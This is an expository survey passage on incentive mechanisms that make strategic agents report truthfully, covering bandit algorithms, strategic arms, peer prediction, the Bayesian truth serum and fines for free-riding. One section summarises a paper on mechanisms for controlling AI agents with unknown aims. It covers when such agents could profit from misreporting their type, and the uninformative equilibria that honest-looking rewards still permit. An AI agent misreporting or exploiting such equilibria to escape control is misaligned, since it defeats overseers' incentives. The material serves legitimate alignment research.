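Hu and Duan's repair of Thompson sampling, in *Truthful mechanisms for linear bandit games with private contexts*, deals with this simpler case, because the system assigns each agent an arm. Ordinary Thompson sampling experiments more on some contexts than on others, which gives agents a reason to misstate theirs. The repaired version works as follows in each round:

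1. For every possible context $\chi_i$, compute $p(\chi_i)$, the list of probabilities with which ordinary Thompson sampling would choose each arm.
2. Find new lists $q(\chi_i)$ that are as close as possible to the old ones but give no agent a reason to lie. Closeness is measured by the largest change in any single probability.
3. Publish the new lists and the current estimates, ask the agent for its context, and draw an arm from the list for the context it reports.
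4. Observe the reward and update the estimates.

Step 2 is a *linear program*, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. Its central constraint is

$$\chi_i^\top \hat\Theta\,\bigl[q(\chi_i) - q(\chi_j)\bigr] \ge 0 \quad\text{for all } i \ne j.$$

The columns of $\hat\Theta$ are the arms' estimated weights, so $\chi_i^\top \hat\Theta$ lists what an agent with context $\chi_i$ can expect from each arm. The constraint means that this agent expects at least as much from the arm probabilities for its own context as from those for any other context. Another constraint keeps each arm's average probability, weighted by how common each context is, the same as under ordinary Thompson sampling. The program therefore moves experiments between contexts without changing the total number of experiments.

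In the earlier example, the estimates favored arm 1 in both contexts, but ordinary Thompson sampling gave it to context 1 with probability 0.76 and to context 2 with probability 0.62. Any difference between the two would lead agents to report whichever context gets arm 1 more often, so the program has to make them equal. If five agents in six have context 1, everyone gets arm 1 with probability 0.74. Agents with context 2 now try arm 2 only 26% of the time instead of 38%, although the algorithm's estimates for them are less certain. But their data is now labeled correctly, so the algorithm can eventually learn that arm 2 suits them better. Once the estimates favor different arms for the two contexts, no agent gains by lying, and the program keeps the ordinary probabilities. With three or more arms, some agents may still gain by lying for a while after that, because the algorithm is still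 experimenting heavily.

Giving every context the same weighted average always satisfies the constraints, so the program has a solution. To save computation, Hu and Duan also propose averaging only within groups of contexts whose agents have a reason to imitate one another. Agents then gain nothing by lying when there are two contexts, but with more, averaging can leave a context's agents worse off than before, and they may gain by claiming to belong to a different group.

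The mechanism's regret grows like $\ln T$, as it does for ordinary Thompson sampling with honest agents, compared with $T^{2/3}$ for explore-then-commit. The proof covers two contexts with normally distributed priors and noise. If both contexts have the same best arm, the constraint on overall probabilities lets Hu and Duan bound the number of wrong choices as they would for ordinary Thompson sampling. If the best arms differ, they must also show that rounds in which an agent would want to lie become rare. The constants in the bound are large. With a gap of 0.3 between arms, one term exceeds 25,000 after a million rounds, so the result mainly describes long-run growth. In simulations with more contexts and six arms, regret also grew more and more slowly, but the extra regret from ensuring truthfulness rose with the number of contexts.

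In the example with equal probabilities, honesty is no better than lying. Hu and Duan can sometimes add a small margin that makes honesty strictly better, but their condition for doing so can hold only if there are more arms than contexts.

### Arms that want to be chosen

Truthful Thompson sampling and the restaurant rules work because what agents want depends on what they observed. A patient who reacted badly to a drug wants a lower chance of getting it again, so the treatment odds the patient chooses reveal the reaction. But a seller wants a platform to recommend its product whether the product is good or bad. All sellers would make the same claims if claims were free, so the platform needs claims to cost more for sellers of bad products.

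In *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017), the arm that the principal picks privately receives a reward, passes on as much of it as it likes and keeps the rest. The arms might be contractors or investment managers whom the principal hires. A report of high earnings is then credible because the arm has to hand over the money.

Ordinary learning algorithms do badly here. Suppose arm 1 always earns 1 and arm 2 always earns 0.8. If they compete, arm 1 passes on slightly more than 0.8, the algorithm soon picks arm 1 almost every time, and arm 1 keeps about 0.2 per round. If neither passes on anything, the algorithm picks each about half the time, and they keep an average of 0.5 and 0.4 per round. Braverman and colleagues prove that for any algorithm with low regret against arbitrary reward sequences, in some cases the arms have an approximate equilibrium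 like this second outcome, and the principal's average income goes to zero. The arms can sustain it even if they see only which arm the principal picks. Other equilibria may be better for the principal.

The paper's own mechanism works like an auction. The principal plays each arm once and treats the amount $w$ that the arm passes on as a statement of its average reward $\mu$. It then offers the arm with the highest $w$ nearly all the remaining rounds, on condition that it pays the second-highest $w$ each time. If the arm ever fails to pay, the principal drops it. Finally, every arm gets some extra rounds in which it can keep everything, and a higher $w$ earns more of them. An arm that loses the auction can therefore expect

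$$(\mu - w) + \mu + \mu\,(c + \ln w),$$

where $c$ is a constant chosen so that the number of extra rounds is positive for an honest arm. Raising $w$ slightly costs the arm 1 per unit now and gains it $\mu/w$ per unit later. These balance at $w = \mu$, so honesty is best. An arm also has no reason to exaggerate to win the auction, since it might then have to pay more than it earns.

The principal gets about the second-best arm's average, or 0.8 per round in the example. Braverman and colleagues show that no mechanism can guarantee more, because the best arm only has to offer slightly more than its nearest rival. A principal with one excellent arm and several worthless ones may therefore get almost nothing. The mechanism assumes that arms know their own averages from the start and can sometimes pass on more than they have just earned.

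Ben Yahmed and colleagues remove both assumptions. An arm that cannot go into debt must pass on nothing in a round where it earned nothing. One can adapt the earlier mechanism by playing every arm for a fixed trial period, but an arm can then keep money throughout the trial without losing any rounds. The bonus needed to prevent this grows with the length of the trial, and regret rises to order $T^{2/3}$.

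The debt-free mechanism instead plays the arms in rotation and drops each one when its payments fall clearly below the leader's, so an arm that keeps money shortens its own trial. Once a single arm remains, the principal keeps playing it unless its average payment falls detectably below the runner-up's. At the end, the principal refunds the winner's payments above the runner-up's average, and each losing arm gets a bonus that is larger the closer its payments came to the leader's. Each arm then does best by passing on everything, whatever the others do. In the example, arm 1 hands over 1 per round and gets 0.2 back, so the principal nets 0.8. Regret is logarithmic only when the arms' averages are well separated. In the worst case, it grows like $\sqrt{KT \ln T}$ for $K$ arms.

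How much the principal can secure depends on the arms' motives. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite earlier work on arms that care only about how often the principal picks them. Such arms are willing to pass everything on to the principal, so standard algorithms can secure the best arm's average instead of the second-best arm's.

In *COBRA*, where agents exaggerate their options' features to be chosen more often, the principal makes no payments and deters lies by excluding agents. To check an agent, the principal uses the other agents' reported features and observed rewards to estimate how features translate into rewards. It permanently excludes the agent if a low estimate of what the agent's claimed features should have earned exceeds a high estimate based on the agent's observed rewards. When every agent is honest, the principal with high probability never excludes anyone.

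This test needs enough data from other agents. In one of the paper's examples, agent 1's option is worth 1/2 and agent 2's is worth 1/4, but agent 2 claims a feature value that would make its option worth 1. The principal always picks agent 2 and never tries agent 1, so it has nothing to compare agent 2 with and loses 1/4 in every round. The regret guarantee under exaggeration therefore gets worse as an agent's options become less like the others'. It also assumes that the exaggeration has not distorted the principal's estimates too much. A lying agent can also cause trouble for honest agents, because its false features enter the data the principal uses to test them.

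Both approaches go beyond choosing a decision rule, since the principal receives money in one and observes true rewards in the other.

### Indifferent agents and unknown aims

Even when agents care about the decision and their preferences are known, the principal may be unable to learn anything from them. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) studies competing firms that report private information to a mediator and receive advice on prices. The mediator has no information of its own and cannot pay anyone. One motivating case is software that recommended apartment rents based on nonpublic data from competing landlords.

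If each firm privately knows its costs, the mediator can never do better than giving no advice, whatever the distribution of costs. Low-cost firms gain most when rivals charge high prices, because they earn more on each sale. To keep them honest, the mediator would have to advise rivals to charge more after a report of low costs. But rivals who expect a competitor to have low costs also expect it to charge less, so they want to lower their own prices and wouldn't follow that advice.

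If firms instead know their own demand, communication can work, provided the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. A firm that reports low demand must accept lower prices from its rivals on average. The mediator compensates the firm by sometimes revealing that every firm reported low demand.

An agent with no stake in the decision, such as the diner who never returns, is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so the honesty condition holds only as $0 \ge 0$. The principal can give the agent a stake by making its next meal or treatment depend on the report, but only if there is a next one and the agent cares about it.

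Lying is harder to prevent when agents' aims are unknown. Suppose two reports lead to different chances of getting some arm. An agent that wants only that arm will send the report that makes it more likely, whatever the agent saw. So if agents might have any aim, the only rule under which nobody gains by lying is one that ignores their reports. Smaller mistakes about preferences can also give agents a reason to lie. Truthful Thompson sampling assumes that patients want the reward that the system measures. A patient who gives nausea more weight than that measure does may gain by lying even though every constraint in the linear program holds.

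Tian's framework makes the agent's objective part of its private type, so the principal can ask about it too. The honesty condition must then hold for every combination of objective and observation that the principal considers possible. But two agents with the same objective will rank the principal's offers the same way unless what they saw changes what they want or what they expect others to report. By asking about objectives, the principal may therefore learn what an agent wants without learning what the agent saw.

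## Paying agents according to other agents' reports

No decision rule can give a diner who will never return a reason to be honest. *Peer prediction* instead pays an agent according to how its report compares with other agents' reports. It relies on the fact that what an agent observes changes what it expects others to report. After eating bad noodles, for example, a diner thinks it more likely that the next customer's noodles will be bad too.

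If this works, the principal can use correlated observations in place of verification, so it needs a second diner rather than an inspector. It also needs payments that agents value, which Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) note in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* can be points or course grades instead of money. But they assume that agents care only about the payment, which excludes a diner who wants to send customers to a friend's restaurant. If the principal knows roughly how much the lie is worth to such a diner, it can still make the payments large enough to outweigh it.

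### Why paying for agreement fails

Let 1 stand for a good meal and 0 for a bad one, and suppose two diners at the same restaurant have these experiences with the following probabilities:

$$P(1,1)=P(0,0)=0.4,\qquad P(1,0)=P(0,1)=0.1.$$

Half of all meals are good, and the two diners have the same experience 80% of the time. The simplest scheme pays each of them 1 when their reports match. If both are honest, each earns 0.8 on average. Neither gains by lying alone, because a lie cuts the chance of a match to 20%. But if both always report "good", whatever they ate, each earns 1 with less work. This is an *uninformative equilibrium*, a stable pattern in which reports do not depend on what agents saw.

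When one answer is much more common than the other, honesty may not be an equilibrium. Suppose the probabilities are instead $P(1,1)=0.75$, $P(1,0)=P(0,1)=0.1$ and $P(0,0)=0.05$, so that 85% of meals are good. If one diner has a bad meal, the chance that the other did too rises from 15% to 33%. The other diner still probably had a good meal, so a diner who wants their reports to match will say "good" even after a bad meal.

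Better-informed agents can have the same problem. The following example adapts one from *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013) to restaurants. Restaurant A is better with probability 40%, B is slightly better with probability 35%, and B is far better with probability 25%. Diner 1 knows which restaurant is better but not by how much. Diner 2 can tell only whether B is far better, and if it isn't, thinks A is more likely to be better. When diner 1 knows that B is better, an honest diner 2 would still name A with probability 58%, so diner 1 names A too. Diner 2 then does best by always naming A. Both diners therefore always name A, which is worse with probability 60%, even though diner 1 knows which restaurant is better.

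Paying for agreement has nevertheless worked well in practice. In the ESP Game, two players see the same image and score when they type the same word, and the game has collected labels for over a hundred million images. Waggoner and Chen explain this success by proving that agreement payments can elicit the players' common knowledge. Common knowledge is enough to label a picture of a dog, but a principal exploring an unfamiliar noodle bar needs information that only its customers have.

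Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the original peer-prediction method in 2005. As Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, describe it, the principal converts each report into a forecast of another agent's report and pays for the forecast's accuracy. The payment follows a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which forecasters do best on average by stating their true beliefs. One such rule pays

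$$2p(x)-\sum_y p(y)^2$$

when the other agent reports $x$ and the forecast gave that report probability $p(x)$. With 85% good meals, the principal converts a report of "bad" into a forecast that the other diner will say "good" with probability 2/3. This is exactly what a diner with a bad meal believes, so an honest report earns the most.

The method has two weaknesses. The principal must know in advance how the agents' signals are correlated, and uninformative equilibria can still pay more than honest reporting. In the example with equally common good and bad meals, this rule pays honest diners an average of 0.68 each, but 0.92 each if both always report "good". Shnayder and colleagues cite a proof by Jurca and Faltings that such higher-paying equilibria are unavoidable when two agents answer a single yes-or-no question and report nothing else.

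Waggoner and Chen prove two broader limits. Any scheme with a finite number of possible reports has an uninformative equilibrium, so a designer can at most make that equilibrium pay badly. A scheme also cannot make honesty strictly best in every situation unless its payments depend on how the agents' information is related. If one agent can distinguish two situations that look identical to everyone else, the others report the same thing in both, so the report that pays best in one also pays best in the other. Peer prediction therefore cannot motivate honest reports of a signal that only one agent has any information about.

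### Correlated agreement

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two approaches that don't require knowing the correlations in advance. The principal can ask agents for them directly, or give each agent several similar tasks. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, took the second approach for questions with two possible answers. They observed that agents who always give the same answer agree as often on different tasks as on the same task, whereas honest agents agree more often on the same task.

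In the simplest version of the resulting *correlated agreement mechanism*, an agent earns 1 if its report on a task matches a peer's report on that task, and loses 1 if it matches the peer's report on a different task. Writing $r_i^k$ for agent $i$'s report on task $k$, agent $i$ receives

$$\mathbf{1}[r_i^k=r_j^k]-\mathbf{1}[r_i^k=r_j^\ell],\qquad \ell\ne k.$$

Here the tasks are restaurants that both diners have visited. If good and bad meals are equally common, honest diners' reports match 80% of the time for the same restaurant and 50% of the time for different restaurants.

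| What the two diners do | Average pay for plain agreement | Average pay under correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Both always report "good" | 1.0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| One always reports "good", the other is honest | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| One reports the opposite, the other is honest | 0.2 | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 |
| Both report the opposite | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |

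Shnayder and colleagues give a short proof that honesty is best. For each pair of signals, they compute

$$\Delta_{xy}=P(x,y)-P(x)P(y),$$

which measures how much more often the pair occurs on the same task than on different tasks. In the example, $\Delta$ is +0.15 for each matching pair and −0.15 for each mismatched pair. The average payment is the sum of $\Delta$ over the signal pairs for which the two reports agree. Honest diners agree on exactly the pairs with positive values and earn 0.3, and nobody can do better than collecting every positive value and no negative one. Diners who always say "good" agree on all four pairs, and the values cancel.

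Unlike paying for plain agreement, the mechanism also works when 85% of meals are good. After a bad meal, an honest report earns 0.33 − 0.15 = 0.18 on average, while a false one earns −0.18. Averaged over all meals, though, an honest report earns only 0.055, less than a fifth of what it earns in the other example. This low average matters if agents must make an effort to form a judgment, which was Dasgupta and Ghosh's main concern. An agent that makes no effort earns zero, so the principal has to scale up the payments until they make honest work worth the effort, and by much more when almost every answer is the same.

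The guarantee depends on three conditions about the tasks and the agents:

- The tasks are independent and similar enough that agents cannot tell them apart except through their signals.
- The signals are positively correlated, so that seeing one answer makes it more likely that the peer saw the same answer.
- Each agent uses one strategy across all its tasks.

Agents could earn high payments by breaking the third condition together. Suppose both diners review restaurants in the same order, and the penalty compares each report with the peer's previous one. By alternating between "good" and "bad", they would always match on the same restaurant and never on the previous one, earning 1 each time without tasting anything. The principal can prevent this by shuffling the tasks separately for each agent. Shnayder and colleagues prove that, with shuffling, an agent that changes its strategy from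 task to task earns the same on average as one that uses a fixed mixture of those strategies. Shuffling doesn't help if agents can sort tasks by a shared irrelevant cue, such as the first letter of a restaurant's name. An agent that learns from its earlier payments also violates the condition, because its strategy depends on what happened on other tasks.

Under these conditions, honest reporting by both agents is an equilibrium, and no other pair of strategies pays more. The only other pair that pays as much is for both agents to report the opposite of what they saw. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) shows that the two-answer mechanism has just three types of equilibrium: both agents are honest, both flip their answers, or both give uninformative reports. The uninformative equilibria pay nothing.

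Dasgupta and Ghosh add a way to remove the bad equilibria. If there is any chance that each task has a trusted reviewer who reports honestly and is right more than half the time, full effort and honesty become essentially the only equilibrium, even if the principal doesn't know who the trusted reviewers are. But the incentive may be tiny. If everyone else always says "good" and an agent has a 1% chance of being paired with a trusted reviewer, an honest agent earns 0.003 on average in the first example, so the payments would have to be very large to justify real effort.

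### Why honesty and joint flipping look the same

Kong and Schoenebeck prove that a principal who knows nothing about the distribution of signals cannot always pay honesty more than joint flipping. Take two towns that are mirror images, with 85% good meals in town A and 85% bad meals in town B. Honest diners in A send exactly the same pattern of reports as flipping diners in B, so a principal who has only the reports must pay them the same. For the same reason, honest diners in B must earn the same as flipping diners in A. If honesty always paid more, then

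$$\text{honest}_A>\text{flipped}_A=\text{honest}_B>\text{flipped}_B=\text{honest}_A,$$

which is impossible.

Feng and colleagues note that one more bit of information, which answer is more common, is enough to tell honest reports from flipped ones. A principal who knows that most meals in town are good would recognize flipped reports because most of them would be negative. This doesn't work when good and bad meals are equally common, but the principal could then check the reports on a single restaurant of known quality. Joint flipping also seems unlikely in practice, because agents would have to coordinate and would earn no more than they would by reporting honestly.

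### Ratings and rankings

With more than two possible answers, agents can gain by blurring their reports. Suppose diners rate meals as bad, fair or good, with these values of $\Delta$:

| | Bad | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad** | 0.07 | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| **Fair** | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| **Good** | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.16 |

If only identical ratings count as agreement, honest diners earn 0.07 + 0.03 + 0.16 = 0.26. But if both diners report every fair meal as bad, they earn 0.26 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.32, because they also collect the two values of 0.03 where one had a bad meal and the other a fair one.

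Shnayder and colleagues fix this by counting two ratings as agreeing whenever their $\Delta$ is positive. Honest diners now earn 0.32 as well, so they gain nothing by blurring. The principal needs to know only which values of $\Delta$ are positive, and it can estimate this from the reports if there are enough tasks. Their bound on the number of tasks needed grows with the cube of the number of possible answers.

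The general version has a weaker guarantee, *informed truthfulness*. No pair of strategies pays more than honesty, and any pair in which an agent ignores its signal pays strictly less, but some lies that depend on the signal may pay the same as honesty. In the example, diners who call every fair meal bad still earn 0.32, because the mechanism counts "bad" and "fair" as agreeing with the same ratings. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives the condition for honesty to be strictly best when the peer is honest, which is that no two answers have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations.

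These complications are common in real ratings. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses, covering 104 questions. Counting only identical grades as agreement would have been safe for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more. With the correction, about half of all questions met the condition that no two grades share the same pattern. The data are reported grades, which may differ from what the graders thought, so they only approximate the signals.

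Paying agents simply for agreeing with each other can work if they rank options instead of rating them. In the mechanism from *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), each agent ranks several items and earns more for each pair that a randomly chosen peer puts in the same order. When asked for a rating, a diner who thinks most restaurants are good may hide a bad meal to match the majority. But if nothing distinguishes restaurants A and B in advance, neither ranking is the popular one, and a diner who preferred A has reason to think that a peer probably did too.

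The proof requires that the items look alike in advance and that each agent is more likely to see any two items in their true order than in the reverse order. Several standard statistical models of ranking satisfy these conditions, and agents may differ in how accurate they are. If the other agents are honest, no other ranking gives an agent a better chance of earning at least a given amount than an honest ranking does, whatever the amount. Honesty is therefore also best for agents who dislike risk, which would not be guaranteed if it only maximized the average payment. Agents may also have seen much more than they report, as when a reviewer knows the details of several papers but reports only a ranking. In tests on simulated rankings and on real preferences among types of sushi, payments tracked the quality of reports better than under the other mechanisms tested.

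Prior reputations can undo this result. Suppose everyone believes that a famous restaurant has a 90% chance of being better than the noodle bar, and each diner judges the pair correctly 80% of the time. A diner who preferred the noodle bar expects a peer to agree only 38% of the time, and so earns more by ranking the famous restaurant first. Agents could also earn the maximum if they all ranked the options alphabetically. Chen and colleagues' stronger guarantee, that honesty earns more than other coordinated strategies, therefore holds only if agents have no shared labels, such as names, to coordinate on.

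### Paying for information

Correlated agreement is a special case of a more general method. Kong and Schoenebeck propose paying each agent according to the *mutual information* between its reports and a peer's, which measures how much one set of reports helps to predict the other. One such measure is

$$MI(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}\bigl|P(x,y)-P(x)P(y)\bigr|.$$

In the example with equally common good and bad meals, this comes to 0.6 for honest diners, twice what the correlated agreement mechanism pays them. The better-known Shannon measure gives 0.28 bits.

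The argument for honesty uses the *data processing inequality*. A strategy turns a signal into a report, and this step can't add information about what a peer will report. If a diner randomly flips one report in ten, the Shannon measure falls from 0.28 to 0.17 bits. A diner who ignores the meal when reporting provides no information and earns nothing. Losing information in one agent's reports also tends to lower what the other agents earn, and can never raise it.

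With enough tasks to estimate the probabilities accurately, no strategy pays an agent more than honesty, whatever strategies the others use. Kong and Schoenebeck's exact result assumes infinitely many tasks. This guarantee is stronger than that of correlated agreement, under which an agent whose peer flips every answer does best by flipping too. However, an agent that lies consistently is paid as much as an honest one. If one diner always reports the opposite of the truth and the other is honest, correlated agreement pays −0.3, but the mutual information is the same as if both were honest. The reports then contain the right information, but the principal may not know whether to reverse them.

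The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Prelec proposed in 2004, needs only one question. Each agent answers it and predicts how the other agents' answers will be distributed. The principal pays for accurate predictions and for answers that are more common than predicted. If a fraction $f$ of agents give an answer and a randomly chosen agent predicted that a fraction $p$ would, the second payment for that answer is proportional to $\ln(f/p)$.

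For example, suppose half of all restaurants are good, and 80% of diners enjoy a good restaurant while 20% enjoy a bad one. A diner who enjoyed the meal predicts that 68% of diners did, and one who didn't predicts 32%. At a good restaurant, 80% of diners report enjoying the meal, but their predictions average only 61%. The answer "enjoyed it" is more common than predicted and scores 0.31 on average, while the opposite answer scores −0.62. A diner who enjoyed the meal can't be sure that the restaurant is good, but expects to score 0.13 by answering honestly and −0.43 by lying. People who believe they are in the minority can also expect a better score from honesty, because their answer only has to be more common than others predicted.

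The principal doesn't need to know the correlations, but every agent must supply a prediction, all agents must start from the same beliefs, and their signals must be independent once the restaurant's true quality is fixed. Prelec's proof also assumes an unlimited number of agents. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that a later version for small groups loses an important advantage, because agents who all give the same answer can earn the maximum reward. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that people will report their beliefs well, since most people are bad at reasoning about probabilities.

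### Bets on what others will report

*Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) studies auctions in which bidders' private information is correlated, so bidders have information about one another that the seller lacks. It identifies when the seller can use this correlation to earn as much on average as if the seller knew exactly what each bidder was willing to pay. The seller attaches a lottery to each bid, with a prize or penalty that depends on what the others bid.

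Suppose two bidders each value an item at either 10 or 6, with equal probability, and have the same value 80% of the time. The seller gives the item to the higher bidder at the price that bidder stated, and tosses a coin if they tie. An honest bidder gains nothing. A bidder who values the item at 10 but bids 6 wins 10% of the time and saves 4, for an average gain of 0.4. The seller therefore attaches a bet to every bid of 6. The bidder receives 0.2 if the rival also bids 6 but pays 0.8 if the rival bids 10. This bet breaks even on average for a bidder who values the item at 6, but loses 0.6 on average for one who values it at 10, because the rival will probably bid 10. That loss exceeds the 0.4 gained by lying, so bidders do better by bidding honestly, and the seller collects the full value of every sale.

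The bet can deter lying only if the two types of bidder have different beliefs about the rival. If the bidders have the same value only 51% of the time, these beliefs are almost identical, and the bet has to pay about 24 or cost about 25 to deter the same lie. A bidder would then be risking about 25 for an item worth at most 10. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites a proof by Robert that full extraction fails when bidders have limited liability or dislike risk. If two types of bidder have the same beliefs about others but value the item differently, no bet can separate them, because any bet is worth the same to both. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) shows that how widely Crémer and McLean's result applies depends on whether agents' beliefs about others reveal their own preferences.

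Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply this idea to AI agents with unknown aims and abilities. Each agent reports its type, which here includes its beliefs about the other agents. The principal then tells every agent what to do. If the agents take the prescribed actions, agent $i$ receives

$$r_i=\Lambda\Bigl[2\beta_{\hat t_i}(\hat t_{-i})-\sum_{t_{-i}}\beta_{\hat t_i}(t_{-i})^2\Bigr]-u_{\hat t_i}(a,\theta).$$

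Here $\hat t_i$ is the agent's reported type and $\beta_{\hat t_i}$ is that type's belief about the other agents. The bracketed part is the scoring rule from the original peer-prediction method, applied to the other agents' reports, and $\Lambda$ sets its size. The last term subtracts the payoff that an agent of the reported type would get from the actions $a$ in state $\theta$, so an honest agent no longer cares which actions the principal prescribes. An agent that takes any action other than the prescribed one gets a reward of minus infinity.

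An agent that misreports its type makes a worse forecast of the others' reports, and it loses $\Lambda$ times the squared distance between its true and claimed beliefs. The lie may also help it a little, because the reward then cancels the wrong preferences, but with a large enough $\Lambda$ the loss always exceeds this gain. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that if each of an agent's possible types has different beliefs about the others, the principal can make honesty and obedience an equilibrium for any rule that the agents can carry out.

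Their example has two agents and two equally likely states. In state 1, both agents see H. In state 0, one sees H and the other sees L. The principal wants both to take action 1 in state 1 and action 0 in state 0, but both agents always prefer action 1. An agent that sees H believes the other saw H with probability 2/3, while an agent that sees L is certain the other saw H. With $\Lambda=1$, an agent that saw H scores 5/9 on average if it reports H and 1/3 if it reports L. An agent that saw L scores 1 if it reports L and 7/9 if it reports H. An honest report scores 2/9 more on average in both cases, and the principal always gets the right actions.

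The same rewards allow an uninformative equilibrium in which agent 1 always reports H and agent 2 always reports L. Agent 1 scores 1/9 and would score −1 by switching, while agent 2 scores 1 and would score 7/9 by switching. The principal then always prescribes action 0, which is right only half the time. Agent 2 prefers this to the honest equilibrium, where it would average 2/3. Bergemann and colleagues show that honesty is an equilibrium, but they do not show that it is the only one.

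In the result, unlimited rewards make obedience certain, since no preference can outweigh an infinite penalty, and they let the principal exploit very small differences in belief. If two types' beliefs differ by one percentage point on each of two possibilities, and an agent could otherwise gain up to 1 by lying, then $\Lambda$ must be about 5,000. Paying people on this scale would usually be impossible. Bergemann and colleagues argue that rewards for AI agents can be unlimited, since increasing them need not cost any money. The agent must still value the reward as the model assumes, and the principal must be able to see its actions. The general formula also uses the true state, but in the two-agent example the principal needs only the reports and the actions.

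The requirement that different types hold different beliefs may be harder to meet. Two agents that saw the same thing but want different outcomes may well expect the same reports from others, in which case the principal can't distinguish them with any score based on those reports. An agent's aims might affect its beliefs if, for example, it assumes that other systems with similar training share those aims. Even then, the principal would have to know exactly how beliefs differ between types, because the formula converts a reported type into a forecast on the agent's behalf. A related method for training language models on peer scores gets these probabilities from an expert model instead, so it depends on that model's accuracy.

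## Penalties and hidden tests when the designer sees only reports

Bergemann and colleagues' unlimited penalty for disobedience works only because their principal can see what each agent does. Suppose instead that ten hospitals test the same drugs and pool their findings, but keep their patient records private. The principal sees only the estimates the hospitals send in, not which drug each patient received or how the patient fared. A hospital can then give its patients whichever drug looks best on the other hospitals' evidence and send in an estimate based on little or no testing.

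### How little a free-rider needs to see

Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, compare a learner working alone with a free-rider that can watch another learner. The lone learner's total regret must grow at least logarithmically with time, but the free-rider's can stay below a constant, even if it sees only which arms the other learner plays and not the rewards. The free-rider plays whichever arm the other learner has played most often. This is a mistake only if the other learner has spent at least half its time on inferior arms. If the other learner uses a standard algorithm such as UCB, the chance of that falls so fast that the expected number of mistakes is finite.

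The agent being copied must do well reliably, not just on average. Jung and colleagues describe a learner that, on rare occasions, spends a long stretch playing the arm that looks worst. Its average regret is still logarithmic, but the regret of an agent copying it is no longer bounded.

Free-riding is also harder when agents have different tastes, because an agent may learn little from another's reward without knowing that agent's type. Jung and colleagues prove that a free-rider may then need to know both the other agents' contexts and their rewards to do better than logarithmic regret. But when agents want the same thing, hiding rewards won't stop free-riding, so the principal has to penalize it.

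### Fining estimates that differ too much

Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use fines in *Collaborative Learning under Strategic Behavior*. All $M$ agents face the same *linear bandit*, in which each action is a list of $d$ features and its average reward is a sum of those features with unknown weights $\theta^*$. From time to time, each agent reports an estimate of the weights. The principal sends back a summary of the other agents' data and may fine the agent. Each agent tries to minimize its regret plus its fines.

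Agents following the LSHON protocol choose actions using only the data they had at the last exchange. Each plays the action with the highest plausible reward given that data, and later reports its best estimate from everything it has seen. All honest agents have the same data after an exchange and the rule involves no randomness, so they all play the same actions. The principal can therefore work out which actions an honest agent played without seeing them, and then work backward from the agent's estimate to a summary of the rewards it was based on.

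The principal's protocol, MONPEN, calls for reports whenever the group's data has grown by a set factor. It compares each agent's estimate with one based on the other agents' new data, which the agent has not yet seen. With a single unknown weight, the comparison is

$$z=\frac{\hat\theta_{\text{agent}}-\hat\theta_{\text{others}}}{\sqrt{v_{\text{agent}}+v_{\text{others}}}},$$

where each $v$ is the variance that the estimate would have if everyone had explored as instructed. The true weight cancels out in the subtraction, so the principal doesn't need to know it. If everyone is honest, $z$ follows a standard normal distribution. The fine is

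$$\frac{\sqrt{2\pi z^2}}{(1+z^2)^{1+c}}\,e^{z^2/2}-\frac1c,$$

where $c$ is a small positive constant. With several weights, the principal averages the fine over them.

The formula looks odd because it is built to cancel the normal distribution. For an honest agent, $x=z^2$ has density $e^{-x/2}/\sqrt{2\pi x}$, so the expected fine is

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{dx}{(1+x)^{1+c}}-\frac1c=0.$$

An agent that explores too little has a noisier estimate, so $z$ has a variance $\sigma^2$ above 1. The density then falls only like $e^{-x/2\sigma^2}$, too slowly to offset the growth of $e^{x/2}$, so the expected fine is infinite. Adding a constant bias to the estimate shifts the mean of $z$ away from zero, which also makes the expected fine infinite. If the others are honest, an agent therefore does best by exploring as instructed and reporting honestly.

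For example, suppose ten agents should each take 100 samples, and the noise in each sample has variance 1. If one agent takes only 50, the variance of its $z$ rises from 1 to 1.9. With $c=0.1$, the value in the paper's main experiment, the fines are as follows:

| Size of $z$ | Fine |
|---|---|
| 0 | −10 (the agent receives 10) |
| 1 | −8 |
| 2 | −4 |
| 3 | 44 |
| 4 | 1,314 |
| 5 | about 93,000 |

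An honest agent pays a fine about 2% of the time, and the agent that skipped half its samples pays one about 10% of the time. Most of the deterrent comes from rare, very large fines. If the principal could collect no more than 1,000, skipping half the samples would cost the agent only about 11 on average.

When everyone is honest, each agent's regret grows like $d\sqrt{T/M}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with $d\sqrt{T}$ for an agent working alone. Collaboration reduces regret by a factor of $\sqrt M$, or to about a third with ten agents. No scheme can improve on this rate, because even a single learner taking all $MT$ turns would have total regret of order $d\sqrt{MT}$, or $d\sqrt{T/M}$ per agent.

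### How the fines performed in experiments

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested the fines on MovieLens, a set of film ratings. Ten agents chose among 1,682 films, described by 100 features, for 4,096 rounds. The results are averages over three runs. One agent free-rode by always choosing the film that looked best, though it reported its estimates honestly. It had lower regret than the others but paid so much more in fines that it ended up worse off overall.

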